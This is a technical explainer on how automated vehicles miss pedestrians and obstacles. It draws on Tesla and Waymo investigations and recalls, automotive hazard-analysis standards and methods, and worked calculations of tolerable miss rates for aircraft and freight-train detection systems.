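- It asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of false negatives.

The last request involves the same trade-off as setting a detector's confidence threshold, because reducing false braking in fog may increase the number of missed objects. NHTSA has not claimed that Tesla's changes had this effect. It also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras.

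Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. It has not yet published its findings, and the evidence so far supports a serious concern about the visibility check but does not show how often the check fails.

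Digital Trends also reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD switched on, but they had not yet confirmed that FSD was active. If it was not, the crash has no bearing on what FSD can detect.

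### Closed ramps and floodwater

Waymo filed two recalls in 2026, both involving driverless cars that drove where they should not have. The filings suggest different causes.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* places the event in San Antonio and reports no injuries. The recall covers 3,791 automated driving systems that might slow but not stop in the same situation.

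The car slowed for the water, so its detector had not missed it, and the filing suggests the fault lay in the car's rules for deciding what to do. Perception may still have contributed, because the car could have recognised water but underestimated its depth. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the filing does not rule this out. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive if flooding is likely. This reduces the risk whichever part of the software was at fault, so it does not show the cause either.

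The second recall covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns motorway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". This comes close to an official record of a missed object, but "recognize" could also mean that the cars detected the signs and failed to understand that they closed the ramps, which would still be an error in the system's output.

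The other events in that filing are harder to classify. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a poor decision and the second a miss, but the wording doesn't specify which applied to which car. The remedy improves recognition of construction zones and gives higher priority to avoiding them.

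Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Because the cars share their software, several can miss the same closed ramp before anyone intervenes.

### A child behind a parked vehicle

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had emerged from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact.

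If that account is right, the detector missed nothing, because a camera or lidar cannot register a child who is completely behind a vehicle. A miss starts when enough of the child is in view to detect and ends when the system reports a person.

Even a brief miss would have mattered at this distance. Suppose the brakes act 0.5 seconds after detection and slow the car at 7 m/s², as in the earlier stopping example. If a child appeared 7.4 m ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph, the car would hit the child at about 6 mph. If the car failed to detect the child for one 0.1-second frame, the impact speed would rise to about 9 mph (15 km/h). An investigator therefore needs the sensor recordings and the time of the first detection, accurate to about a tenth of a second, to distinguish occlusion from a brief miss. Waymo's summary does not provide them.

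Whether the car should have been driving more slowly past a place where children might be hidden is a separate question about its planner. The planner can allow for people the car cannot see, and even a car with a perfect detector can drive too fast for its view of the road.

### What crash reports leave out

Classifying these cases depended on how much the companies disclosed. The Tempe crash is the best documented because Uber gave the NTSB its software's classifications and path predictions, which ordinary crash reports do not contain. In its July letter, NHTSA had to ask Tesla for vehicle logs, video and a reconstruction of what the driver's display would have shown before each crash.

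Recall filings are official documents, but the manufacturers write them. Waymo left the fields for the cause and for any warning blank in both of its 2026 filings, and the same fields in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, on the Cruise recall, contain only "NR". Early accounts can also omit the most important facts. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, without disclosing that it had dragged her. Nobody could have learned from that account alone that the car had misread the collision.

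Some crashes do not appear in the records at all, or appear late. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA received Tesla's report on the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months later, in June 2024. Of the nine crashes, seven were identified through mandatory crash reports or the media and two through Tesla, with none identified through a car owner's complaint. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that identified three further deaths from federal records, parts of which are redacted in the public versions.

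Complete crash reports would still not give a miss rate, because they leave out every miss that did no harm. The expected number of reported crashes caused by misses is:

- Reported crashes = encounters × miss rate × probability that a miss causes a crash × share of crashes reported

Suppose two fleets each encounter a million pedestrians and report every crash. One fails to detect 1,000 pedestrians, and 0.5% of those misses cause a crash. The other fails to detect 100, and 5% of those misses cause a crash. Both fleets report five crashes, although the first misses ten times as many people. Its misses may cause crashes less often because its streets are slower or its drivers are more attentive, and this difference could disappear if the fleet moved to faster roads.

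Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows how little warning crash reports can give. Its test cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Across all its test locations, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months of autonomous driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two. It hit a bent bollard in one, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Those totals don't show how often the software had relabelled someone crossing the street who then got across safely.

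The nine Tesla crashes don't give a crash rate either. Dividing them by 3.2 million vehicles would be misleading, because many drivers may rarely use FSD and few kilometres involve blinding glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help show how much FSD is used, but not how often it is used in glare.

Company reviews and public reports can reveal misses that cause no harm. Waymo mentions no collision in any of the 13 construction-zone events in its filing, but it learned enough from them to change its software. The company owns its cars and reviews their behaviour, so it can find errors that never reach a crash database. When NHTSA investigated how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, two of its four initial cases were public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Such reports depend on someone noticing the car behaving oddly. If a car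 misses a pedestrian on the pavement and drives past as it would have done anyway, the miss can be found only by comparing the car's recorded sensor data with its object list.

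## How hazard analysis handles an error without a fault

Crash reports reveal a miss only after it has done harm. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for dangerous behaviour and its causes while they are still designing the car. Two international standards govern this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken.

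### ISO 26262: from malfunction to integrity level

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 distinguishes faults, errors and failures much as Avižienis and colleagues do, but defines a fault as an abnormal condition. An object list that omits a pedestrian therefore contains an error, but there may be no fault behind it.

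The standard's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts with what the car does, not with its parts. Analysts list the ways a function could malfunction, combine each malfunction with driving situations, and rate the resulting hazardous events. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out the three scales:

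- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events below level A are rated QM, for "quality management", and ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures for them. For events rated at least S1 and C1, adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event rated S3 and C3 can therefore fall anywhere from A to D, depending only on its exposure rating.

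The integrity level applies to a safety goal and to every requirement that engineers derive from it, and it determines how rigorous their work must be. At level C, for example, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully when an error occurs, and at level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, as Salay and colleagues show.

Analysts could rate a driverless car's failure to stop at a stop sign at a busy junction as S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. The safety goal would then be that the car must stop at stop signs. Engineers would look for faults that could violate this goal, such as a loose camera cable, a memory error or a programming mistake that deletes the sign from the list of detected objects. But the network can also miss the sign when it receives a clear image and processes it exactly as built. This would violate the safety goal too, and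 engineers looking only for faults would not list it as a cause because nothing has malfunctioned.

### ISO 21448: from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It describes how a triggering condition in the scene activates a functional insufficiency, which is a limit in the specification or performance of some part of the system. That part then produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour by the car.

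Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) trace a missed stop sign through this chain twice in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. All four work for Bosch, a car-parts supplier.

| Step | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the insufficiency | The network is brittle, so a small change to the scene can alter its output | The training data contained no similar signs |
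| Triggering condition | An adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network | A type of stop sign the network has never seen |
| Output insufficiency | The network misses the sign | The network does not recognise the sign correctly |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car may not stop | The car may not stop |

The last two rows are nearly the same, but their remedies differ. Training the network on misleading patterns could help in the first example, while a monitor that flags unfamiliar input could help in the second. Abrecht and colleagues therefore advise engineers to start from the sources of insufficiencies, which they call safety concerns. They list fourteen, grouped by whether they stem from the open world, the data, the network or how engineers evaluate it.

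A wrong output doesn't always lead to hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops, although a benchmark would record an error.

The two standards also divide sensor problems between them. Possenti and colleagues assign damaged lenses, miscalibration and software errors to ISO 26262, and treat rain or fog as triggering conditions under ISO 21448. They note that the two kinds of problem often interact. For instance, a scratched lens might matter only when the sun is low, and an analyst who considered the scratch and the sun separately could overlook the combination.

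No team can list every triggering condition. ISO 21448 therefore distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, usually with numerical targets. It also requires them to monitor cars in the field, because the world changes after training. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are absent from many datasets. A detector would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, although they move much faster than people on foot.

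### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO published it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must eventually replace with another type of document or withdraw. Abbaspour and colleagues still cite the 2024 edition in their 2026 paper and describe it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), the specification applies to models that produce inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition includes trained detectors but excludes programs that only follow predefined rules.

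It mainly adds a set of development steps for such models. Engineers derive safety requirements for the model, link each one to requirements for the dataset, test the model alone and within the larger system, and monitor it in use. If they modify the model, they have to approve it again before releasing it.

For the unfamiliar stop sign, the model requirement could be to recognise every type of stop sign in the operating domain, and the matching dataset requirement would be to include examples of each. Comparing the dataset with the list of types would then reveal the missing type before the car encountered it on the road.

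Abbaspour and colleagues work through a longer example, for software that checks whether a car is inside its operating domain. One hazard is that the software might not detect that the car is about to leave the domain. They derive a requirement from this hazard to compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must start alerting the driver and slowing the car within 100 milliseconds. They offer the example as a proof of concept and give no evidence for these numbers.

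To use the specification, engineers must already have analysed the whole car and written requirements for it. Nolte and colleagues criticise it for offering no method for deriving the model's requirements from those for the car. Engineers have to work out for themselves which images to collect for a requirement such as "the car must stop".

### Do neural networks need a different analysis?

Salay and colleagues argue that the existing failure analysis in ISO 26262 also works for neural networks. They accept that networks have distinctive faults, such as a flawed training set or learning algorithm. But they say these faults can only raise the error rate, and so lead to a single kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take the same form.

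The main reply is that a network has no complete specification. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour fully and check each stage of the design against that specification. A training set cannot replace the specification because it contains only some of the possible inputs. Salay and colleagues raise this problem themselves, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues to suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". If no rule determines what the network should compute from a given image, engineers cannot trace a miss to the point where the computation departed from the rule.

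The claim about failures holds for their effects, because the planner responds only to the object list, and a pedestrian missing from that list has the same effect whatever the cause. "Incorrect output" is a broad category, and a late report can have different consequences from a wrong label, but analysts of ordinary software also have to make such distinctions.

The claim is weaker for finding and removing causes. A programmer can correct the line of code that deletes a detection and leave the rest unchanged, but retraining a network may also change its behaviour on many other images. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different result even with the same data, which makes networks hard to debug and limits the reuse of earlier safety assessments.

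The claim about specification is also partly right. People don't need a complete definition of "pedestrian" to recognise a miss, because an annotator can usually see that someone is there. Engineers can also write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest that if pedestrians must be less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall, software can filter out taller detections. However, this rule removes only false alarms. To catch misses, engineers would need a rule for when an image must contain a pedestrian, and they cannot write that rule completely.

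The difficulty also arises with precisely defined categories, such as stop signs. Regulations fix a sign's shape, colour and wording, yet a network can miss one that is faded, tilted or half covered by a branch. Abrecht and colleagues explain that a description of the operating domain can cover weather, road layout and road users, but not every possible arrangement of pixels. A detector with hand-written rules would have the same problem.

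Nolte and colleagues make a similar argument in their position paper, whose contributors include engineers from MAN, Mercedes-Benz and Infineon. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open world in which a car drives, whatever technology it uses. In their hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The analysis has four steps:

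1. Analysts identify the hazardous behaviour, which is driving past the parked vehicles too fast to slow down in time.
2. They set a safety goal that the car must prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
3. They trace the behaviour to a gap in the specification, which doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain pedestrians.
4. They add hidden areas to the specification and, if the car uses a trained model, require labelled examples of them in its training data.

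Only the second half of the last step depends on using a neural network. But the example favours Nolte and colleagues' argument, because the pedestrian is hidden and the mistake lies in the specification. If she were in plain view and the network missed her, the first two steps would stay the same, but the search for a cause would lead to the network or its data. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that trained models complicate this search, because engineers can't easily interpret the models' internal calculations and slight changes to the input can alter the output significantly.

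Neural networks therefore need a different search for causes, but the analysis of what the car might do and whom it might hurt stays the same. Similarly, only some of the software techniques in ISO 26262 carry over unchanged. Salay and colleagues found that a network can be tested as a sealed box, for example by trying values at the edge of the permitted range, without changing the tests. A walk-through, in which people examine a program step by step, needs adapting because nobody can read a network's weights the way they read a program. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network.

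### Guidewords

Automatic emergency braking for the pedestrian beside the van shows how the main methods of hazard analysis differ. The first, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. Analysts combine guidewords such as "more" or "less" with properties such as pressure to imagine what could go wrong in a pipe. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapt this to the information that perception passes to the software that decides what the car does. They use ten guidewords, including a new one, "intermittent". Applying four of them to the pedestrian gives these entries:

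| Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | Perception does not report her | The car does not brake |
| Late | Perception reports her after the last safe moment | The car brakes but still hits her |
| Other than | Perception reports her as a static object | The car does not expect her to move into its path |
| Intermittent | Perception reports her in some images and not in others | The car brakes late or erratically |

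For each deviation, analysts also record the driving situation, the likely causes and any new safety requirements. Molloy and McDermid cite the Tempe crash as an example of both the "late" and "intermittent" guidewords. "Other than" also fits, since the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The guidewords separate errors that a benchmark would count together as misses. They also cover false alarms and misreadings, such as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

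Not every deviation is dangerous. Molloy and McDermid show an image of a level crossing in which a detector finds the pedestrian most at risk but misses others behind that person. They consider this arguably safe, so an analyst has to know the situation before calling a miss a hazard.

The results also depend on careful reasoning about each entry. In Molloy and McDermid's table for emergency braking, a reported distance that is too long makes the car brake too early. This appears to be backwards, because a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle brakes too late. They list the correct effect for cruise control, where the car ends up too close to the vehicle in front.

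Engineers can learn little from the guidewords about why a network misses something. Molloy and McDermid list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" among the causes of unrecognised lane markings. That includes errors by the network, but it does not show engineers what to change.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) apply guidewords at three levels in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a YOLO detector to find a dock. At the first level, which covers the whole vehicle, they identify misclassification as a possible cause of a crash. At the second level, which covers the development of the network, they trace low accuracy to labelling mistakes and to missing or incomplete data. The third level covers the network's internal layers. Analysts who stopped at the first level might recommend a second sensor without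 checking the labels.

### Failure mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and how each failure would affect the system. For the emergency brake, the list might include a camera that sends no images, a computer that restarts and a brake valve that sticks. The method suits such failures well, and Molloy and McDermid note that it often leads to requirements for detecting and responding to them.

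Engineers can add an entry to the hazard analysis for a detector that leaves a pedestrian out of its list. They can easily state the effect, which is that the car does not brake. In many versions of the method, they also record how the system would detect each failure, and it may have no way to detect this one. That is useful to know, but a single entry for "missed pedestrian" does not distinguish between misses caused by darkness, reflective clothing and hidden legs.

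The method can also miss dangers that arise when each component works as designed. The track resets and delayed braking in Tempe were both part of Uber's software design, so a list of component failures might have included neither. Molloy and McDermid write more generally that methods focused on failure don't explicitly assess whether the intended function is safe.

### System-theoretic process analysis

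System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it models software, sensors, brakes, people and their surroundings together. For the emergency brake, the analysis could go as follows:

1. Analysts draw the control structure. The braking software controls the brakes and receives information from perception, and the driver can brake as well.
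2. They look for unsafe control actions, such as not braking for a pedestrian in the car's path, braking too late, or releasing the brakes too soon.
3. They turn each one into a constraint, for example that the software must brake while the car can still stop in time.
4. They look for scenarios that would violate the constraint. Perception might have missed the pedestrian, the software might be holding back braking to avoid false alarms, or someone might have switched the emergency brake off.

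The last two scenarios both occurred in Tempe, and neither required a broken component. The method can therefore reveal dangerous design decisions that a list of component failures leaves out. But it explains the missed pedestrian no better than FMEA does, because "perception did not report her" does not identify which images would cause the miss.

Molloy and McDermid found that STPA has limitations when a driver and a car share control, although they say analysts can extend the models to deal with this. They prefer guidewords for perception, where the main concern is the flow of information. STPA also doesn't rate risks by itself. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes combining STPA with a HARA so that analysts can link each unsafe control action to hazards, losses and measures of risk.

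### Hazards from components rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM under ISO 26262 can cause a serious hazard, especially if it uses artificial intelligence, although engineers sometimes assume that it cannot.

The main example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar nearby road for one of these motorways and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

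They rate this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, a total of 6, which gives a rating of QM. They also reason that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. Under ISO 21448, however, the remaining risk must be assessed because the same severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. The low exposure rating cannot exclude the event at this stage.

The QM rating also depends on assumptions about the driver. If drivers with their hands off the wheel react so late that the event is rated C3, the total rises to 7 and the rating rises to level A.

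The example involves a false report, but the reasoning also applies to missed objects. Analysts could rate a detector QM because they expect an attentive driver to brake whenever it misses something, and they could be wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues show that the two standards can treat the same event differently, but they don't show that the resulting danger is common. They assume, for discussion, that the remaining risk in their example is too high.

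### Combining safety and security analysis

An adversarial patch can hide an object, as darkness or an unusual posture can, but someone puts the patch there on purpose. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) therefore combines a HARA with the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The paper applies both to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, opaque decisions, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

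The safety analysis and the threat analysis both include missed objects. In the safety analysis, the network fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions, which could lead to a fatal collision. In the threat analysis, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle so that the network interprets the vehicle as empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact of this attack as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high.

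The two analyses complement each other because exposure is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. An attacker may easily create a situation that rarely occurs by chance, and can choose the time and place where a miss is most dangerous. Some remedies help with both accidents and attacks. For example, a network that is less sensitive to small changes should miss fewer objects in fog and fewer objects altered with a sticker.

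The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the workflow on a real car. The workflow assumes separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, with perception passing a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene to planning.

### Networks that output driving commands

Some driving networks have no such interface. The earliest "end-to-end" networks turned sensor data directly into steering, throttle or braking commands, according to *SSP* (2026). Many newer ones output a planned path. Vision-language-action models, which build on language models that can process images, may also output a description of the scene or an explanation of the manoeuvre.

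The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that vision-language-action models may fail to detect pedestrians or brake for objects that don't exist. But if a network outputs only a steering angle and a braking force, it does not output a list of detected objects from which a pedestrian could be missing. A command to keep driving may mean that the network missed the pedestrian, or that it detected her and did not respond.

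One way to check whether the network missed a pedestrian is to remove her from the recorded image and run the network again. If the commands stay the same, her presence made no difference to them. This is alarming if she was in the car's path, but reasonable if she was standing well back on the pavement. The test therefore identifies misses only in scenes where the car should have responded.

Analysts can still use the methods that start from the car's behaviour. They can rate a failure to brake in a HARA, or treat it as an unsafe control action in STPA. They can also still use guidewords, by applying "no", "late" or "less" to the braking command instead of the pedestrian's position. "Other than" can no longer reveal a wrong label, because the network outputs no labels. FMEA has only one large component to analyse between the camera and the brakes.

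Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end networks. The standard relies on dividing a system into components that people can understand and check separately. Engineers might find parts of an end-to-end network that seem to have distinct functions, such as finding lanes, but retraining the network on slightly different data can change those parts arbitrarily, so an earlier analysis of them might no longer apply.

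In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of SimLingo, a neural network that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs driving actions and a commentary. They defined five functions and combined them with nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They then rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of the resulting events, and used the results to build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

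One of the five functions is to process camera information properly, and missing a pedestrian would count as a malfunction. But the safety case concentrates on dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse and the car obeying without checking for people behind it. Its top-level claim also applies only to a simulator and to a car whose sensor is a camera. The safety case therefore offers little evidence about how often such a network would miss a pedestrian on a real street.

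The commentary might help investigators find misses. If it describes the road as clear while the car is driving towards someone, the network has probably missed that person. However, the commentary is another output of the same network, and it need not match the reasons for the driving commands. It could include a pedestrian the network fails to brake for, or omit one the network steers around.

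## Setting and proving a tolerable miss rate

Hazard analysis often produces a numerical requirement, such as a limit on how often a driverless train may overlook an obstacle. It isn't obvious what a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 would mean for a neural network, because engineers normally fix the weights before release. The network then gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so its chance of being wrong about any particular image is either 0 or 1.

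### Why a fixed network has a failure probability

The answer given by Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, is that the chance lies in the images. The network is fixed, but nobody knows which image the camera will take next. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as a sum over all possible images *x*:

- Probability of failure = Σ **1**(*x*) × Pr(*x*)

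Here Pr(*x*) is the probability that image *x* occurs in operation, and **1**(*x*) is 1 if the network's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result is the share of images the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs.

Suppose 90% of the images of a certain kind of sign show it in clear light, 9% in rain and 1% against a low sun. The network always finds the sign in clear light and in rain but never against the sun, so its failure probability is 0.01. At an airport where 5% of the images are against the sun, the same network has a failure probability of 0.05.

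In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call the same quantity the "probability of misclassification per random input". They tie it to an operational profile, without which a failure probability is incomplete. The profile describes how often each kind of input will occur in use.

Unlike a random hardware fault, a miss by the network recurs in every aircraft that runs the same software. The average miss rate over all signs can therefore be low even if every aircraft misses the same faded sign.

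### From a limit per flight hour to a limit per image

Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network checks the footage for No Entry signs. If the network detects one, the system alerts the pilots. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the alert.

The pilots can go without an alert because the system is out of action, or because it is running normally but has missed the sign. An earlier safety assessment of the same system treated a missed sign as a loss of the alert. Pai corrects this by classifying it as a malfunction, because the braking system and the cockpit warning system can both be working when the sign is missed. The limit is the same under either classification.

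The derivation starts from that limit and works down to a single image:

1. Pilots are supposed to watch for the signs themselves, so a missing alert only slightly reduces the safety margin. Aviation guidance calls this a minor effect and allows it to occur with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. Missed signs receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, for an average flight of four hours.
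3. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so the allowance is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this as a limit per flight, but it works as a limit per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.
4. The system has 12 images in which to detect a sign. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, with 3 s for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs 66 m to stop. Detection starts at 85 m, which leaves about 1.2 s, or 12 images at ten a second.
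5. The software confirms a sign once the network has detected it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

The last step requires a model of how misses combine. Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability *p*, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

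- Probability of failure = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. For *p* = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. The total reaches the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124, so Pai requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10% of images, which leaves some margin.

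A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. The result is sensitive to the confirmation threshold, as the same formula shows for *p* = 0.1.

| Detections required out of 12 | Probability of missing the sign | Within 2 × 10⁻⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| 8 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | No |

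Requiring fewer detections reduces the number of missed signs but makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger an alert. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. He also assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and a scene without objects that resemble the sign.

The choice of formula also affects the tolerable miss rate. The earlier assessment used a Poisson distribution, an approximation for rare events, to require five detections and allow a per-image miss rate of up to 19%. Under the binomial formula, the failure probability for those settings is 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance per sign.

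### What independence between images is worth

The 12 images show the same sign in just over a second, so whatever hides it in one image probably hides it in the next. If misses are fully correlated, the network misses a given sign either in all 12 images or in none. With a 10% miss rate per image, it then misses 10% of the signs, regardless of the confirmation rule.

Real misses will fall somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of the signs are so faded that the network never finds them, and that it misses the others in 8.2% of images, independently. The average miss rate is still 10% per image.

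| How misses occur, at 10% per image | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Always for 2% of signs, independently for the rest | 0.02 | 100 times |
| In all 12 images or in none | 0.1 | 500 times |

All three networks meet the per-image requirement, but only one meets the limit Pai derived it from. Even if a network detected every other sign perfectly, it could always miss at most one sign in 5,000 and stay within that limit.

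Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false because the images are correlated. He still uses it to set requirements, but not to verify them. For verification, he says engineers must test the finished system on realistic sequences of images, against both the limit per sign and the limit per image. He justifies using the assumption by arguing that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. He concludes that the requirements are the minimum a network has to meet.

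That is a sound reason for the people training the network to aim for 10%, but, as the table shows, reaching 10% is not a sound reason to accept the network. The most important test counts missed signs, and it needs far more data than one would expect from the per-image figure.

### Redundant channels on a driverless freight train

Designers can also combine several detectors that examine the same scene. The benefit again depends on whether they miss different objects.

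In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated how often such a combination would miss an obstacle in front of an unstaffed freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. They take 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate, partly because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. Railway standards do not yet set a figure for driverless trains.

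Each detection module in their design has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter, a component that combines their outputs, reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels estimate different distances, the voter chooses the shorter one. The complete system has three of these modules and another voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules agree.

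The researchers first drew a fault tree for one module. In it, the module misses an obstacle mainly when the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or when both channels fail together. They then built a probabilistic model of the module and left the two channels' miss rates as variables, so that others could insert better figures. In this model, the result is roughly the product of the two miss rates, and sensor and voter faults hardly affect it.

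They estimated from published results that no current channel would miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and chose 4% for their worked example. They also assumed that an obstacle or a degraded image, such as one taken in dense fog, occurs twice in 24 hours. The calculation is then short:

- One module misses an obstacle: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- Hazard rate: 2/24 per hour × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

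This is about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate. For a single module, the same inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, but this error does not affect the final figure.

The result multiplies six miss rates together, so it assumes that six channels miss obstacles independently. Other assumptions give very different rates.

| Which channels miss the same obstacles | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the tolerable rate |
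|---|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| The three modules, but not the two channels within each | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times higher |
| All six | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times higher |

Even a very small overlap in what the channels miss would be too much. At two encounters a day, the tolerable rate is about one missed obstacle in 830,000. If one obstacle in 100,000 were invisible to all six channels, perhaps because it was the colour of the ballast, the system would exceed that limit even if it detected every other obstacle.

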